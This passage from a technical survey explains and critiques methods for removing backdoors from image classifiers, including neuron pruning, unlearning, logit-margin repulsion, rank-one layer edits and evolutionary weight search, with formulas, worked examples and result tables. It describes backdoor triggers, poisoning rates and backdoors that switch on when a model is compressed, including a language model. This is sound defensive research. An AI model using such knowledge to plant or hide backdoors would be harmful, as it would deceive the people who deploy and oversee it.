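where every δ and ξ again lies between −ε and ε. L is the loss on clean pictures, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's own number. The first term rewards accuracy on clean pictures. The second is the loss under the worst disturbance, so it rewards masks that leave nothing for a disturbance to switch on.

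In the example above, with a mask of zero, the weighted inputs can reach at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The bias is at most −1.8, so the neuron stays inactive. Masking it improves the second term without raising the first. Masking a neuron that the network needs for clean pictures would raise the first term, so its mask tends to stay high.

In practice, Wu and Wang take one step towards the worst disturbance for each batch of pictures, then adjust the masks. After 2,000 rounds they zero the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and return the others to full strength, with no fine-tuning.

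ResNet-18, the network used in the main tests, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 masks to learn, so learning them takes few clean images. The table gives averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10, whose average attack success rate (ASR) before repair was about 98%.

| Clean pictures | ANP: ASR | ANP: accuracy lost (points) | Fine-Pruning: ASR | Fine-Pruning: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
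| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.5 | 2.2% | 7.2 |
| 500 | 1.2% | 1.5 | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 6.5 | 34.2% | 3.6 |

With 500 images, ANP removed 233 neurons, just under 5% of the total, to stop the Blend attack. This cut the ASR from 100% to 0.46% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. These results are some of the best evidence for the view that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor.

ANP worked less well in tests by Lin and colleagues, where it left an ASR of 84.90% against Blend and 36.53% on average. Their version of Blend mixed in a cartoon instead of the random noise Wu and Wang used, and they also used a different network and more poisoned data. ANP is evidently sensitive to some of these choices.

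Choosing the cut-off for pruning is also difficult. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, sets ANP's cut-off by measuring the ASR on test data, which a real defender cannot do. They also ran ANP on networks with no working backdoor, where it lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points with the benchmark's cut-off and by 6.44 points with a rule that never uses the ASR.

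### Choosing neurons by unlearning

Lin and colleagues choose neurons by training the network in reverse. In their method, TSBD, the defender adjusts the weights to increase the loss on clean pictures until accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance on CIFAR-10. Each neuron's score is the total change in its weights:

NWC = Σᵢ |weight i after unlearning − weight i before|

For example, if a neuron's weights go from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.2, −0.1), its score is 0.6. The researchers found that neurons with high scores also changed most when they made the network unlearn triggered pictures. A defender who has no triggered pictures can therefore use clean ones instead. The researchers think this is because backdoor neurons can produce unusually high activations, and raising these is an easy way to worsen the network's answers on clean pictures.

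The defender then goes back to the original backdoored network, selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. Unlike the weights of a pruned neuron, these weights can recover during the fine-tuning that follows. Fine-tuning also penalizes the size of the gradient to stop the backdoor from recovering with them, because backdoored networks had larger gradients than clean ones.

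With 2,500 clean images, TSBD lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ASR fell from 99.19% to 1.01%, and clean accuracy fell from 56.22% to 53.83%. TSBD did worse when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, possibly because the backdoor neurons then stand out less during unlearning.

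Xu and colleagues traced the slight rise in average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 91.34% to 91.70%, to how two of the test networks had been trained. BackdoorBench had trained the WaNet and input-aware networks without lowering the learning rate, so they started out less accurate than they should have been, and any further training helped them. Without these two attacks, average clean accuracy falls. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on a properly trained network with no backdoor, its accuracy fell by 2.59 points.

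### Choosing neurons by Shapley value

A neuron can matter to the backdoor, to normal classification or to both. Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, measure the two roles separately and prune only neurons that score high for the backdoor and low for normal classification. Instead of a clean set, their defender has only a batch of 100 unlabelled pictures that the network received in use, ten of which contain the trigger.

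The defender first has to find some of those ten. For each picture, the method prunes the neurons that the picture activates most, except those that matter to the network's predictions on the batch as a whole. It then counts how many predictions in the batch change. A triggered picture strongly activates the backdoor neurons, so pruning the neurons it activates most also changes the predictions for other triggered pictures. The method treats the six pictures with the highest counts as triggered.

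It then estimates two Shapley values for each neuron, one for its effect on the ASR and one for its effect on accuracy. It removes the neurons in 40 random orders instead of averaging over every possible order, and stops each run once performance has collapsed, since later removals change almost nothing. For accuracy, it averages the absolute changes so that a neuron with large effects in both directions does not appear unimportant. It uses the network's original predictions as labels.

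Without fine-tuning, this lowered the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 88.18% to 2.32% and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 89.67%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 99.01% to 2.11% and accuracy from 54.31% to 50.12%. Guan and colleagues attribute the larger loss of accuracy there to a shortage of redundant neurons. Choosing neurons by activation instead of Shapley value was less effective, leaving an average ASR of 16.37% on CIFAR-10, with 51.53% for BadNets. The drawback of the method is that the repair can begin only after an attacker has started using the trigger.

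### Logit-margin repulsion

Some backdoors stay inactive until the user compresses the network by rounding its weights, as with the Gemma-2B model, or by pruning it. A defender who examines the original network may therefore find little wrong. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a repair for both these and ordinary backdoors. It adjusts the logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each class before choosing the highest. A trigger raises the target class's logit above the others. If the defender pushes that logit further below the others on clean pictures, the same increase may no longer be enough to make it the highest.

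The defender must first identify the target class. As in TSBD, the method trains the network in reverse on clean pictures until accuracy is near chance. This disrupts normal neurons more than backdoor neurons, so the network's predictions shift towards the target class. The method then picks the class with the highest average log-probability. This choice was correct in every test Yang and colleagues ran.

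The next phase trains the whole network with three losses. Let z be the logits, y the picture's true class and c the suspected target class. The notation (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero.

L₁ = cross-entropy if y ≠ c, and 0 if y = c

L₂ = (z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + m₁)₊ if y ≠ c, and 0 if y = c

L₃ = (max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y + m₂)₊

L₁ is the usual training loss, except that it skips pictures of class c to avoid strengthening that class. L₂ penalises the network unless class c scores at least m₁ below the highest-scoring other class, where m₁ is 3 by default. L₃ penalises the network unless the true class scores at least m₂ above every other class, where m₂ is 0.5. This makes predictions more stable for pictures near a decision boundary. The total loss is L₁ + L₂ + 0.25 L₃.

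Suppose a clean picture of a frog has a logit of 8 for "frog" and 6 for "airplane". The trigger adds 2.5 to the "airplane" logit, raising it to 8.5 and changing the network's answer to "airplane". On the clean picture L₂ is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, so training widens the gap between the two logits. Once the clean "airplane" logit is down to 5, the same trigger raises it only to 7.5 and the answer stays "frog". The margin of 3 would not stop a trigger that added more than 3.

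This phase nearly destroys the network's ability to recognise real airplanes, and the training that restores it could also restore the backdoor. Pruning comes in between to prevent this. The last layer has a table of weights W, with one row for each class and one column for each feature it receives. For each feature j, the method computes

sⱼ = |W_cj after the first phase − W_cj before it|

A high score means the first phase greatly changed the feature's connection to the target class. The method sets the highest-scoring columns to zero, which cuts those features off from every class. It keeps these columns at zero while it fine-tunes the network on clean pictures of all classes.

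The table compares the results with those of Fine-Pruning and magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP), the strongest of the other general-purpose methods in the experiments. All the repairs used 1% clean data. Each cell gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy, in per cent. For the last two rows, Yang and colleagues repaired the network, compressed it, and then measured the result.

| Test | No repair | Fine-Pruning | MNP | Logit-margin repulsion |
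|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary attacks, CIFAR-10 | 96.80 / 95.55 | 24.64 / 89.26 | 3.42 / 93.21 | 0.53 / 95.03 |
| Seven ordinary attacks, ImageNet | 94.18 / 82.50 | 11.73 / 76.12 | 0.95 / 80.23 | 0.68 / 82.26 |
| Backdoor activated by rounding, CIFAR-10 | 99.73 / 91.62 | 84.00 / 90.98 | 0.70 / 86.26 | 0.47 / 91.15 |
| Backdoor activated by pruning, CIFAR-10 | 99.99 / 81.74 | 83.01 / 83.59 | 4.71 / 81.52 | 1.54 / 84.08 |

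The methods differed most on DFST, an attack that hides its trigger in the network's internal features. Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, MNP left it at 20.24%, and logit-margin repulsion reduced it to 0.70%. With only ten clean pictures, logit-margin repulsion still cut the ASR to about 0.5% for BadNets and for an attack with an invisible trigger, although more pictures improved clean accuracy.

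These are the best figures of any method in this group, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that a few neurons carry the backdoor, because the first phase changes weights throughout the network and may produce most of the benefit. After repair, triggered pictures produced internal features close to those of their true classes, so the layers before the classifier had changed too.

An experiment with the losses supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues used BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a low learning rate and few clean pictures so that ordinary training would fail. Ordinary training left an ASR of 92.70%. Using L₁ and L₂ lowered this to 69.57% with a margin of 1 and to 4.84% with a margin of 10. Adding L₃ lowered it to 0.69%. The experiment varied only the losses, so it does not show how much the pruning adds.

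The method also looks for a single target class. Some backdoors instead cause inputs from each class to be misclassified as a different class, so there is no single logit to lower. ANP does not depend on a single target, and it cut the ASR of one such attack from 92.88% to 0.86%.

### When backdoor neurons also do normal work

The main objection to pruning is that the neurons behind a backdoor often help with normal classification too. Liu and colleagues had to engineer this overlap, but it can also arise when an attacker makes no effort to evade pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack leaves all the training labels correct, and the network then learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean inputs. Pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy dropped by four points left the ASR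 unchanged in three cases and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. But that test used only the dormancy rule. On ordinary image classifiers, ANP cut the ASR of two attacks with correct labels to 3.98% and 0.28%.

Pruning enough neurons to remove the backdoor can substantially reduce clean accuracy if no fine-tuning follows. When Lin and colleagues stopped TSBD before its fine-tuning step, clean accuracy was between 81% and 83% for four attacks, about ten points lower than before the repair. ANP and the Shapley method reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.5 and 2.6 points without fine-tuning, probably because both check a neuron's value to normal classification before removing it.

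Resetting individual weights instead of whole neurons can reduce the damage. Lin and colleagues compared the two by resetting just enough to bring the ASR of BadNets to zero. Clean accuracy was 69.53% when they reset whole neurons and 80.94% when they reset only the most-changed weights. Fine-tuning then raised the second figure to 90.72%. Ordinary fine-tuning partly restored the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 7.6% across four attacks, while the gradient penalty kept it below 3%. Sun and colleagues search for new weight values without using gradients, rather than setting the weights to zero.

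A softer mask, which weakens a neuron without removing it, should also preserve more accuracy. ANP uses fractional masks during its search but rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) in effect tested soft masks in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, where they averaged the weights of a pruned network with those of the original. Averaging restores the pruned neurons at reduced strength and leaves the others unchanged. This recovered most of the accuracy but also much of the backdoor, as the third column of figures below shows.

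Their full method repairs the network without any data. It finds the backdoor neurons by making the network unlearn random noise with random labels, then prunes them. Before averaging, it fills the gaps with weights from the surviving neurons. It decides which weights go where using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total distance moved. Distance here is the distance between two neurons' weights, so each gap receives a mixture from the survivors most similar to the neuron that was there. Most of the transferred weight goes to the neurons with the highest backdoor scores.

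The table shows clean accuracy followed by the ASR, both in per cent, on CIFAR-10. The LF attack uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, and the SSBA attack uses a different invisible pattern for each picture.

| Attack | No repair | Pruned only | Pruned and averaged | Gaps filled, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blend | 93.5 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
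| LF | 93.2 / 99.3 | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |

Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 52 points, so for some attacks the removed neurons were also important for classifying clean inputs. Filling the gaps left by pruning recovered much of the lost accuracy. Across 16 combinations of attack and dataset, the full method lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.97 points and always brought the ASR below 20%. The recovery was weakest for SSBA, where the repaired network was still 7.6 points less accurate than the original.

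## Editing one layer chosen by integrated gradients

Pruning a neuron removes its normal function along with its part in the backdoor. A defender can instead keep every neuron and change how one layer responds to the trigger. Yang and colleagues (not the team behind logit-margin repulsion) do this in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification*, from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR. They use integrated gradients to find the layer where an edit should help most, then calculate a small change to that layer's weights. One triggered image and its clean original can be enough to guide the repair. They make the most direct case for locating the responsible layer before changing anything.

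### A layer as an associative memory

An associative memory returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. Yang and colleagues treat a convolutional layer this way. The key k is the list of activations that the layer reads at one location in the picture, and the value v is the list it produces there. Ignoring the offset and the non-linear step, the layer computes

v = Wk

where W is its table of weights. If every key were at right angles to all the others, W could store an exact value for each one. Real keys overlap, so the theory assumes that training has found the best compromise, the W that minimises the total squared error Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖². *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes layers of language models in the same terms.

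On this view, a backdoor is a bad entry in the memory. An image of a frog with a trigger patch produces a key k*, and the layer returns a value that leads the later layers to predict "airplane". Without the patch, the same image produces the value v*, which leads them to predict "frog". The repair makes the layer return v* when it receives k*.

### The rank-one edit

David Bau and colleagues developed this kind of edit for image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), using it, for example, to replace domes with trees. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues applied it to classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). One of their tests resembled backdoor repair. An image classifier labelled mugs, vases and other household objects as iPods when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was stuck on them. The word acted like a backdoor trigger, although nobody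 had planted it. They edited the network to treat the word as a blank area, using a single picture and a copy with the word covered up. The edit corrected all the errors on their photographs of six kinds of object.

The new weights W′ should return v* for k* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Let the stored keys be the columns of a matrix K and their values the columns of V. The matrix C = KKᵀ then records how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Because W already minimises the squared error, WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition W′k* = v* with a Lagrange multiplier Λ changes this to W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

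W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

For a purely linear layer, Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Suppose a layer reads two features, one for green skin and one for the trigger, and has a single output that pushes the network towards "airplane". Its weights are (0, 3). A clean frog has the key (1, 0) and gives an output of 0, while a triggered frog has the key (1, 1) and gives 3. Green skin is common among the stored keys and the trigger's feature is rare, so let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), Λ is −3/1.25 = −2.4, and the new weights are (−0.6, 0.6). The triggered frog now gives 0 and the clean frog gives −0.6. Without C⁻¹, the edit would change both weights by −1.5, making them (−1.5, 1.5), and the clean frog would give −1.5. C⁻¹ steers the change towards directions that are rare in clean pictures, but clean outputs still shift where clean and triggered keys overlap.

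The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, it can alter all 262,144 weights, but only the 512 numbers in Λ are free, so a single pair of pictures can determine the edit.

Real layers also contain normalisation and a non-linear step, so no formula gives Λ exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k* fixed and search for Λ by gradient descent, as do Yang and colleagues. A picture has a key at every location, and Santurkar and colleagues combined these keys by taking the direction in which they are strongest. They found that matching values over the whole picture worked better than matching them only where the changed object was. Yang and colleagues also match values over the whole picture, so their defender does not have to mark where the trigger is.

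Yang and colleagues argue that the rank-one edit is better suited to repairing backdoors than to its earlier use, teaching a classifier to cope with new conditions such as snowy roads. One good reason is that the network already computes the right value v* for the clean picture, so the edit only has to map the trigger's key to that value.

Their formal argument is less convincing. When a network meets a new kind of picture, k* may have a part r that no combination of stored keys can produce, and they say r damages the stored pairs. A backdoored network has trained on triggered pictures, so k* is among its keys and r is zero. But r is at right angles to every stored key, so an edit along r leaves the outputs for all those keys unchanged, and an unfamiliar key should therefore be easier to edit safely.

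### Scoring layers by the likely effect of an edit

Earlier work on classifiers mostly edited late layers, because these represent whole objects rather than just edges or textures. Santurkar and colleagues edited the last convolutional layer in their tests on real photographs. In larger tests, they used validation data to choose among a few late layers, after finding in early trials that editing earlier layers worked less well. Yang and colleagues edited each of eight layers of a ResNet-18 separately and measured how much false confidence remained. The best layer to edit differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and between kinds of fault.

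To predict the best layer, they begin with the gap Δ between the network's outputs on the clean picture x and the triggered picture x̃. If the defender applies only a small fraction η of the edit at layer l, the gap becomes

Δ(η) = Δ(0) − ηG_l + smaller terms

G_l is the initial rate at which the edit closes the gap. If G_l is 2 at one layer and 5 at another, applying a tenth of the edit closes the gap by about 0.2 at the first layer and 0.5 at the second. The defender wants the layer with the largest G_l.

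By the chain rule, G_l depends on how strongly the output responds to the layer's activations and on how the edit changes them. Yang and colleagues estimate the first part with integrated gradients, using the triggered picture as the baseline so that the path runs from triggered to clean. For activation i of layer l, the attribution is

Mᵢˡ = (aᵢˡ(x) − aᵢˡ(x̃)) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢˡ dα

where the gradient comes from the blended picture x̃ + α(x − x̃). To bring in the edit, they multiply the attributions by its direction and take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

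score of layer l = ‖Mˡ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖_F

The layer with the highest score is the suspect layer. At a single location, the score is the length of the attribution list times the length of C⁻¹k*. A layer with lengths of 5 and 0.2 scores 1, while a layer with lengths of 3 and 0.5 scores 1.5. The second layer is the suspect despite its smaller attributions, because its trigger key lies in directions that are less common among other keys.

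The score is only a rough guide to G_l. It ignores signs, so it estimates how much an edit would change the gap but not whether the gap would shrink. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all the activations that enter a layer and halving its weights leaves the network's answers unchanged but halves C⁻¹k* and therefore the score. In their supplement, Yang and colleagues calculate the score differently than in the main paper, multiplying the attributions by C^(−1/2) without using k*. The reported results probably come from that version, which the derivation above does not cover.

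### The repair loop

An edit changes the activations of every later layer, so the best layer for the next edit may be a different one. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* deals with a similar problem by spreading its edits over several layers and recomputing the activations after each one. Yang and colleagues instead score all the layers again. Their loop has five steps:

1. Score every layer using the triggered picture and its clean version, and select the highest.
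2. Apply the rank-one edit to that layer for a fixed number of training rounds.
3. Measure how much accuracy the edit has cost and how large the gap between the two outputs still is.
4. Keep the edited network if the cost is within the accuracy budget. Otherwise, return the last version that was.
5. Repeat until the gap falls below its target.

For backdoors, the limit on accuracy loss was three percentage points and the target gap was 0.1%. As published, the algorithm compares each edited network with the version just before it, so several small losses could together exceed the limit. In the reported backdoor tests, the total loss stayed below three points.

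### Results against backdoors

The main tests used ResNet-18 networks with a half-transparent Firefox logo as the trigger. Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. They compared their edits with fine-tuning, pruning backdoor neurons, P-ClArC and A-ClArC. P-ClArC suppresses the trigger's effect inside the network, and A-ClArC also retrains some layers. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent.

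| Repair | Clean pictures used to guide it | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67 / 99.94 | 69.05 / 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 / 73.07 | 65.95 / 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 / 13.22 | 68.42 / 21.86 |
| Neuron pruning | 20 | 89.70 / 12.19 | 65.59 / 13.81 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97 / 6.21 | 65.42 / 8.09 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53 / 6.32 | 67.17 / 8.73 |
| Editing the last layer | 1 | 92.93 / 2.57 | 67.87 / 3.01 |
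| Editing chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 / 1.34 | 66.77 / 1.61 |
| Editing chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 / 0.26 | 68.84 / 0.12 |

With one pair of pictures, editing the chosen layers removed nearly all of the CIFAR-10 backdoor and lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. Editing only the last layer had already cut the ASR from 99.94% to 2.57%, so choosing the layers removed only a further 1.23 points. Compared with the last-layer edit on ImageNet, choosing the layers lowered the ASR by 1.40 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.10 points, so a defender might reasonably prefer the simpler last-layer edit there.

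Results with a second trigger, a phoenix logo, are better evidence that choosing the layer helps. With one pair of pictures, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 0.65% after editing the chosen layers and 4.49% after editing the last layer. On ImageNet, it was 6.15% with the chosen layers and 15.24% with the last layer. Editing the chosen layers also gave slightly higher accuracy, by 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 points on ImageNet.

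These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the layer score, because one method always edits the last layer, while the other chooses a layer and chooses again after each edit. Yang and colleagues do not report a version that chooses a layer once and keeps editing it. They also report no last-layer result for 20 pairs, so the excellent figures in the bottom row may be due more to the extra pictures than to the choice of layer.

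The repair also worked on versions of the trigger that the defender had not seen. In one test, the network had learned the logo at four levels of visibility, and the defender had one example at a visibility of 0.5. After the edit, the ASR was 5.17% at that level and between 6.84% and 7.91% at the others. In another test, the network had learned the logo in five positions, and the defender had an example with the logo at the bottom right. The ASR fell from above 99% to 6.36% there and to between 8.95% and 9.47% in the three other positions reported. Pruning left the ASR at about 27% to 37% across the two tests. It makes sense that the edit worked in new positions, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location in the picture.

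### How often the score finds the best layer

Yang and colleagues also tested the layer score separately. They edited each layer of a network in turn, ranked the layers by how well the edit worked, and checked whether the layer with the highest score was the best one to edit.

| Network | Networks tested | Layers in each | Best layer scored highest | Best layer in top three | Best layer in top five |
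|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages in the first column of results stand for four out of five, four out of five and one out of two. The score therefore picked the best layer in nine of 12 networks, where random guessing would average about one. This shows that the score is informative, but 12 networks are too few to say how reliable it is. Four successes in five, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Some of the 12 networks had learned to rely on coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, which is a misleading correlation in the data rather than a planted backdoor.

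The reported results include no comparison with a simpler score, such as the length of the attributions without the edit direction, and do not show how often the last layer was the best. So it is unclear how much the projection adds.

A defender with a small network could also skip the score and try every layer, as Yang and colleagues did to find the right answers. Santurkar and colleagues report that each of their edits took a little more than a minute, so trying 16 layers at that speed would take less than 20 minutes. The score is more useful when a network has many more layers or the loop requires many layer choices.

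### Weak points and the replies to them

Yang and colleagues justify comparing layers by stating that the attributions at every layer add up to the same total, the change in output between the two pictures. This is a mistake. Their formula uses the average-gradient shortcut described earlier, so the sum is generally exact only if the layer's activations change linearly between the two pictures.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes two ways to extend integrated gradients to a hidden layer. One treats the hidden layer as the input and changes its activations along a straight line. The other changes the input image along a straight line and tracks the resulting activations. The published formula takes its activation change from the first method and its gradients from the second, so it loses the guarantee that integrated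 gradients provides.

This is why the attribution at h was 2/3 instead of 1 in the earlier example with h = x² and F = h². In their experiments, Yang and colleagues also replace the integral with two gradients, one halfway along the path and one at the clean picture. In the same example, this gives an attribution of 1.25 at h.

This mistake weakens the justification more than the method, because the ranking uses a norm, and the norms of different layers would not be comparable even if the totals were equal. In practice, the exact formula may make little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well attributions predicted the effect of resetting neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. In its first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for the exact method and 457.3 for a cruder one that multiplies a single gradient by the change in activation. They warn that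 the two methods may differ more elsewhere, because the cruder one can fail where a network has saturated.

A larger gap in the evidence is that both triggers are logos blended into the picture. Yang and colleagues say they chose the Blend attack because it strongly pushes the network towards the target class. They argue that its balance of strength and visibility suggests their method would also work on newer attacks, but they report no test of this prediction on WaNet or the input-aware attack. The input-aware attack looks especially difficult for a repair based on one pair of pictures, because each picture has its own trigger and the pair reveals only one.

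The fine-tuning baseline is also weak. Yang and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer, so the table does not compare editing with fine-tuning the whole network, though they gave fine-tuning the same accuracy budget as editing. In the iPod experiment, Santurkar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning every layer from the edited one onwards. This corrected many of the errors, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it often caused other problems, such as making the network associate the word "iPod" with the class of the training picture. The table also omits Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which needs no triggered pictures.

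The most serious practical limit is that the defender must already have a triggered picture and a clean version of it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this in *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, an earlier version of the work, but argue that a single pair is enough and that the defender only has to know that a picture is suspicious, not exactly which pixels form the trigger. They leave detecting such pictures to other methods and suggest combining detection with their edit in future work.

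Their experiment on skin lesions gives the second reply some support. No clean originals existed for these photographs, so the researchers made their own by covering the coloured patches with skin from elsewhere in the same picture. Before the repair, accuracy was 26 points higher on photographs with patches than on those without. Repairing the network with ten pairs of original and covered photographs reduced the difference to 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers edited only the last layer. But coloured patches are easy to see and cover. Someone who cannot see a trigger would find it much harder to make the clean version. In the backdoor tests, the researchers had the exact originals because they had added the trigger themselves.

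The method also uses more data than "one pair" suggests. The matrix C has to be computed from the keys of many ordinary pictures, and Santurkar and colleagues used an entire test set. The loop needs labelled clean pictures too, because it measures accuracy after every edit to decide whether to continue.

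## Ranking layers by Shapley values and searching for new weights

Once a defender has chosen a layer, a formula largely determines the rank-one edit. SHARPEN, which Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, instead finds new weights by trial and error. It ranks the layers with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, selects neurons within the highest-ranked layers, and tries changes to their weights until the trigger stops working. It can change several layers at once.

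The approach comes from software engineering, where some automatic tools fix a program by locating suspicious lines of code and testing changes to them. *Arachne* (2019) applied these two steps to neural networks. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) then used them to remove backdoors with a method called CARE, which SHARPEN later outpaced on VGG16.

### From layers to single weights

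SHARPEN compares the backdoored network with the clean network it was made from. Sun and colleagues run the same triggered picture through both and compute Deep SHAP attributions in each, using a background set of clean pictures. If activation j has an attribution of S_b(j) in the backdoored network and S_c(j) in the clean one, a layer l with n activations gets the score

C_l = (1/n) Σⱼ |S_b(j) − S_c(j)|

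The subtraction removes some of the attributions unrelated to the trigger. In one case study, the background pictures all show springer spaniels, so a triggered picture of anything else differs from them in much more than the trigger. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), who introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, warn that the choice of reference input is critical.

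That case study used VGG16, trained on ten classes of ImageNet and backdoored with BadNets. The last two fully connected layers had the highest scores. Among the convolutional layers, the first two of the three in the final block (conv5_1 and conv5_2) stood out. Sun and colleagues chose these four layers for repair.

The second stage ranks individual activations within each suspect layer by |S_b(j) − S_c(j)| and keeps the top K. In a fully connected layer, each activation belongs to one neuron, whose weights and bias become candidates for repair. In a convolutional layer, the method traces the activation to the filter that produced it and multiplies each of the filter's weights by the input it received. The weights with the largest contributions become candidates. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a weight of 0.73 multiplied by an input of 1.62 contributes about 1.18.

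A high score means that a neuron changed when the network learned the backdoor, not necessarily that it detects the trigger. In the clean network, for example, the important regions for channel 42 of conv5_1 lay over the main object in the picture, but in the backdoored network the channel responded much more weakly. It scored highly at least partly because it had lost some of its normal function.

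Deep SHAP can also miss a neuron that works together with another. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, 3 and 2, and the reference for both is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's simpler rule assigns the whole output of 2 to the second input and nothing to the first, although the Shapley value of each is 1. They add a second rule to correct such cases.

### A bias towards small layers

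The layer score depends on the size of the layer as well as on the backdoor. The signed attributions sum to the same total at every layer. Taking absolute values lets the totals differ between layers, but each total is then divided by the number of activations in the layer.

With the 224 × 224 pixel images used in this test, each conv5 layer of VGG16 has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations, while a standard hidden fully connected layer has 4,096. If the absolute differences added up to 10 in both layers, the fully connected layer would score about 0.0024 and the convolutional layer about 0.0001, nearly 25 times less. Differences of opposite sign within the convolutional layer could narrow this gap by making its sum larger. Even so, the top ranking of the fully connected layers is weak evidence that they carry most of the backdoor. The comparison among the conv5 layers is fairer because they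 are all the same size.

### Searching with CMA-ES

The attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are calculated by counting pictures. A tiny change to a weight usually changes no predicted label, so the gradient of either measure is nearly always zero, which makes ordinary gradient-based training poorly suited to optimizing them directly. SHARPEN therefore searches for new weights with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which only needs to compare candidate solutions and doesn't use gradients.

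As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes it, each round draws λ candidates from a bell-shaped distribution:

xₖ = m + σ N(0, C)

In SHARPEN, each candidate is a list of changes to the selected weights. The mean m starts at zero, which leaves the network unchanged. The step size σ controls how far the candidates spread, and the covariance matrix C controls which weights tend to change together.

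After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best ones and adjusts C to make similar changes more likely. Suppose there are two weights and the two best candidates change them by (1, −1) and (0.6, −1.4). With equal weighting, the new mean is (0.8, −1.2). Both candidates raised the first weight and lowered the second, so the adjustment to C makes changes of opposite sign more likely. σ grows if successive moves of the mean point in similar directions and shrinks if they cancel out.

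The search has to begin with few weights because the matrix has about n²/2 distinct entries for n weights. That is roughly half a million entries for 1,000 weights, and a search over all the millions of weights in VGG16 would need trillions.

### Setting the price of clean accuracy

SHARPEN gives each list of changes δ a score D(δ), and lower is better:

D(δ) = w_pro L_pro(δ)/L_pro(0) + w_acc L_acc(δ) + w_act L_act(δ)/L_act(0) + w_reg ‖δ‖²

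For backdoors, L_pro combines the ASR with clean accuracy. L_acc is the drop in clean accuracy since the start, or zero if accuracy has risen. L_act is the squared distance between the repaired network's activations on triggered pictures and the original network's activations on clean ones. The last term penalises large changes to the weights. Sun and colleagues set w_acc to 20, w_act to 1 and w_reg to 0.001. Inside L_pro, they weight clean accuracy at 40 and the ASR at 5.

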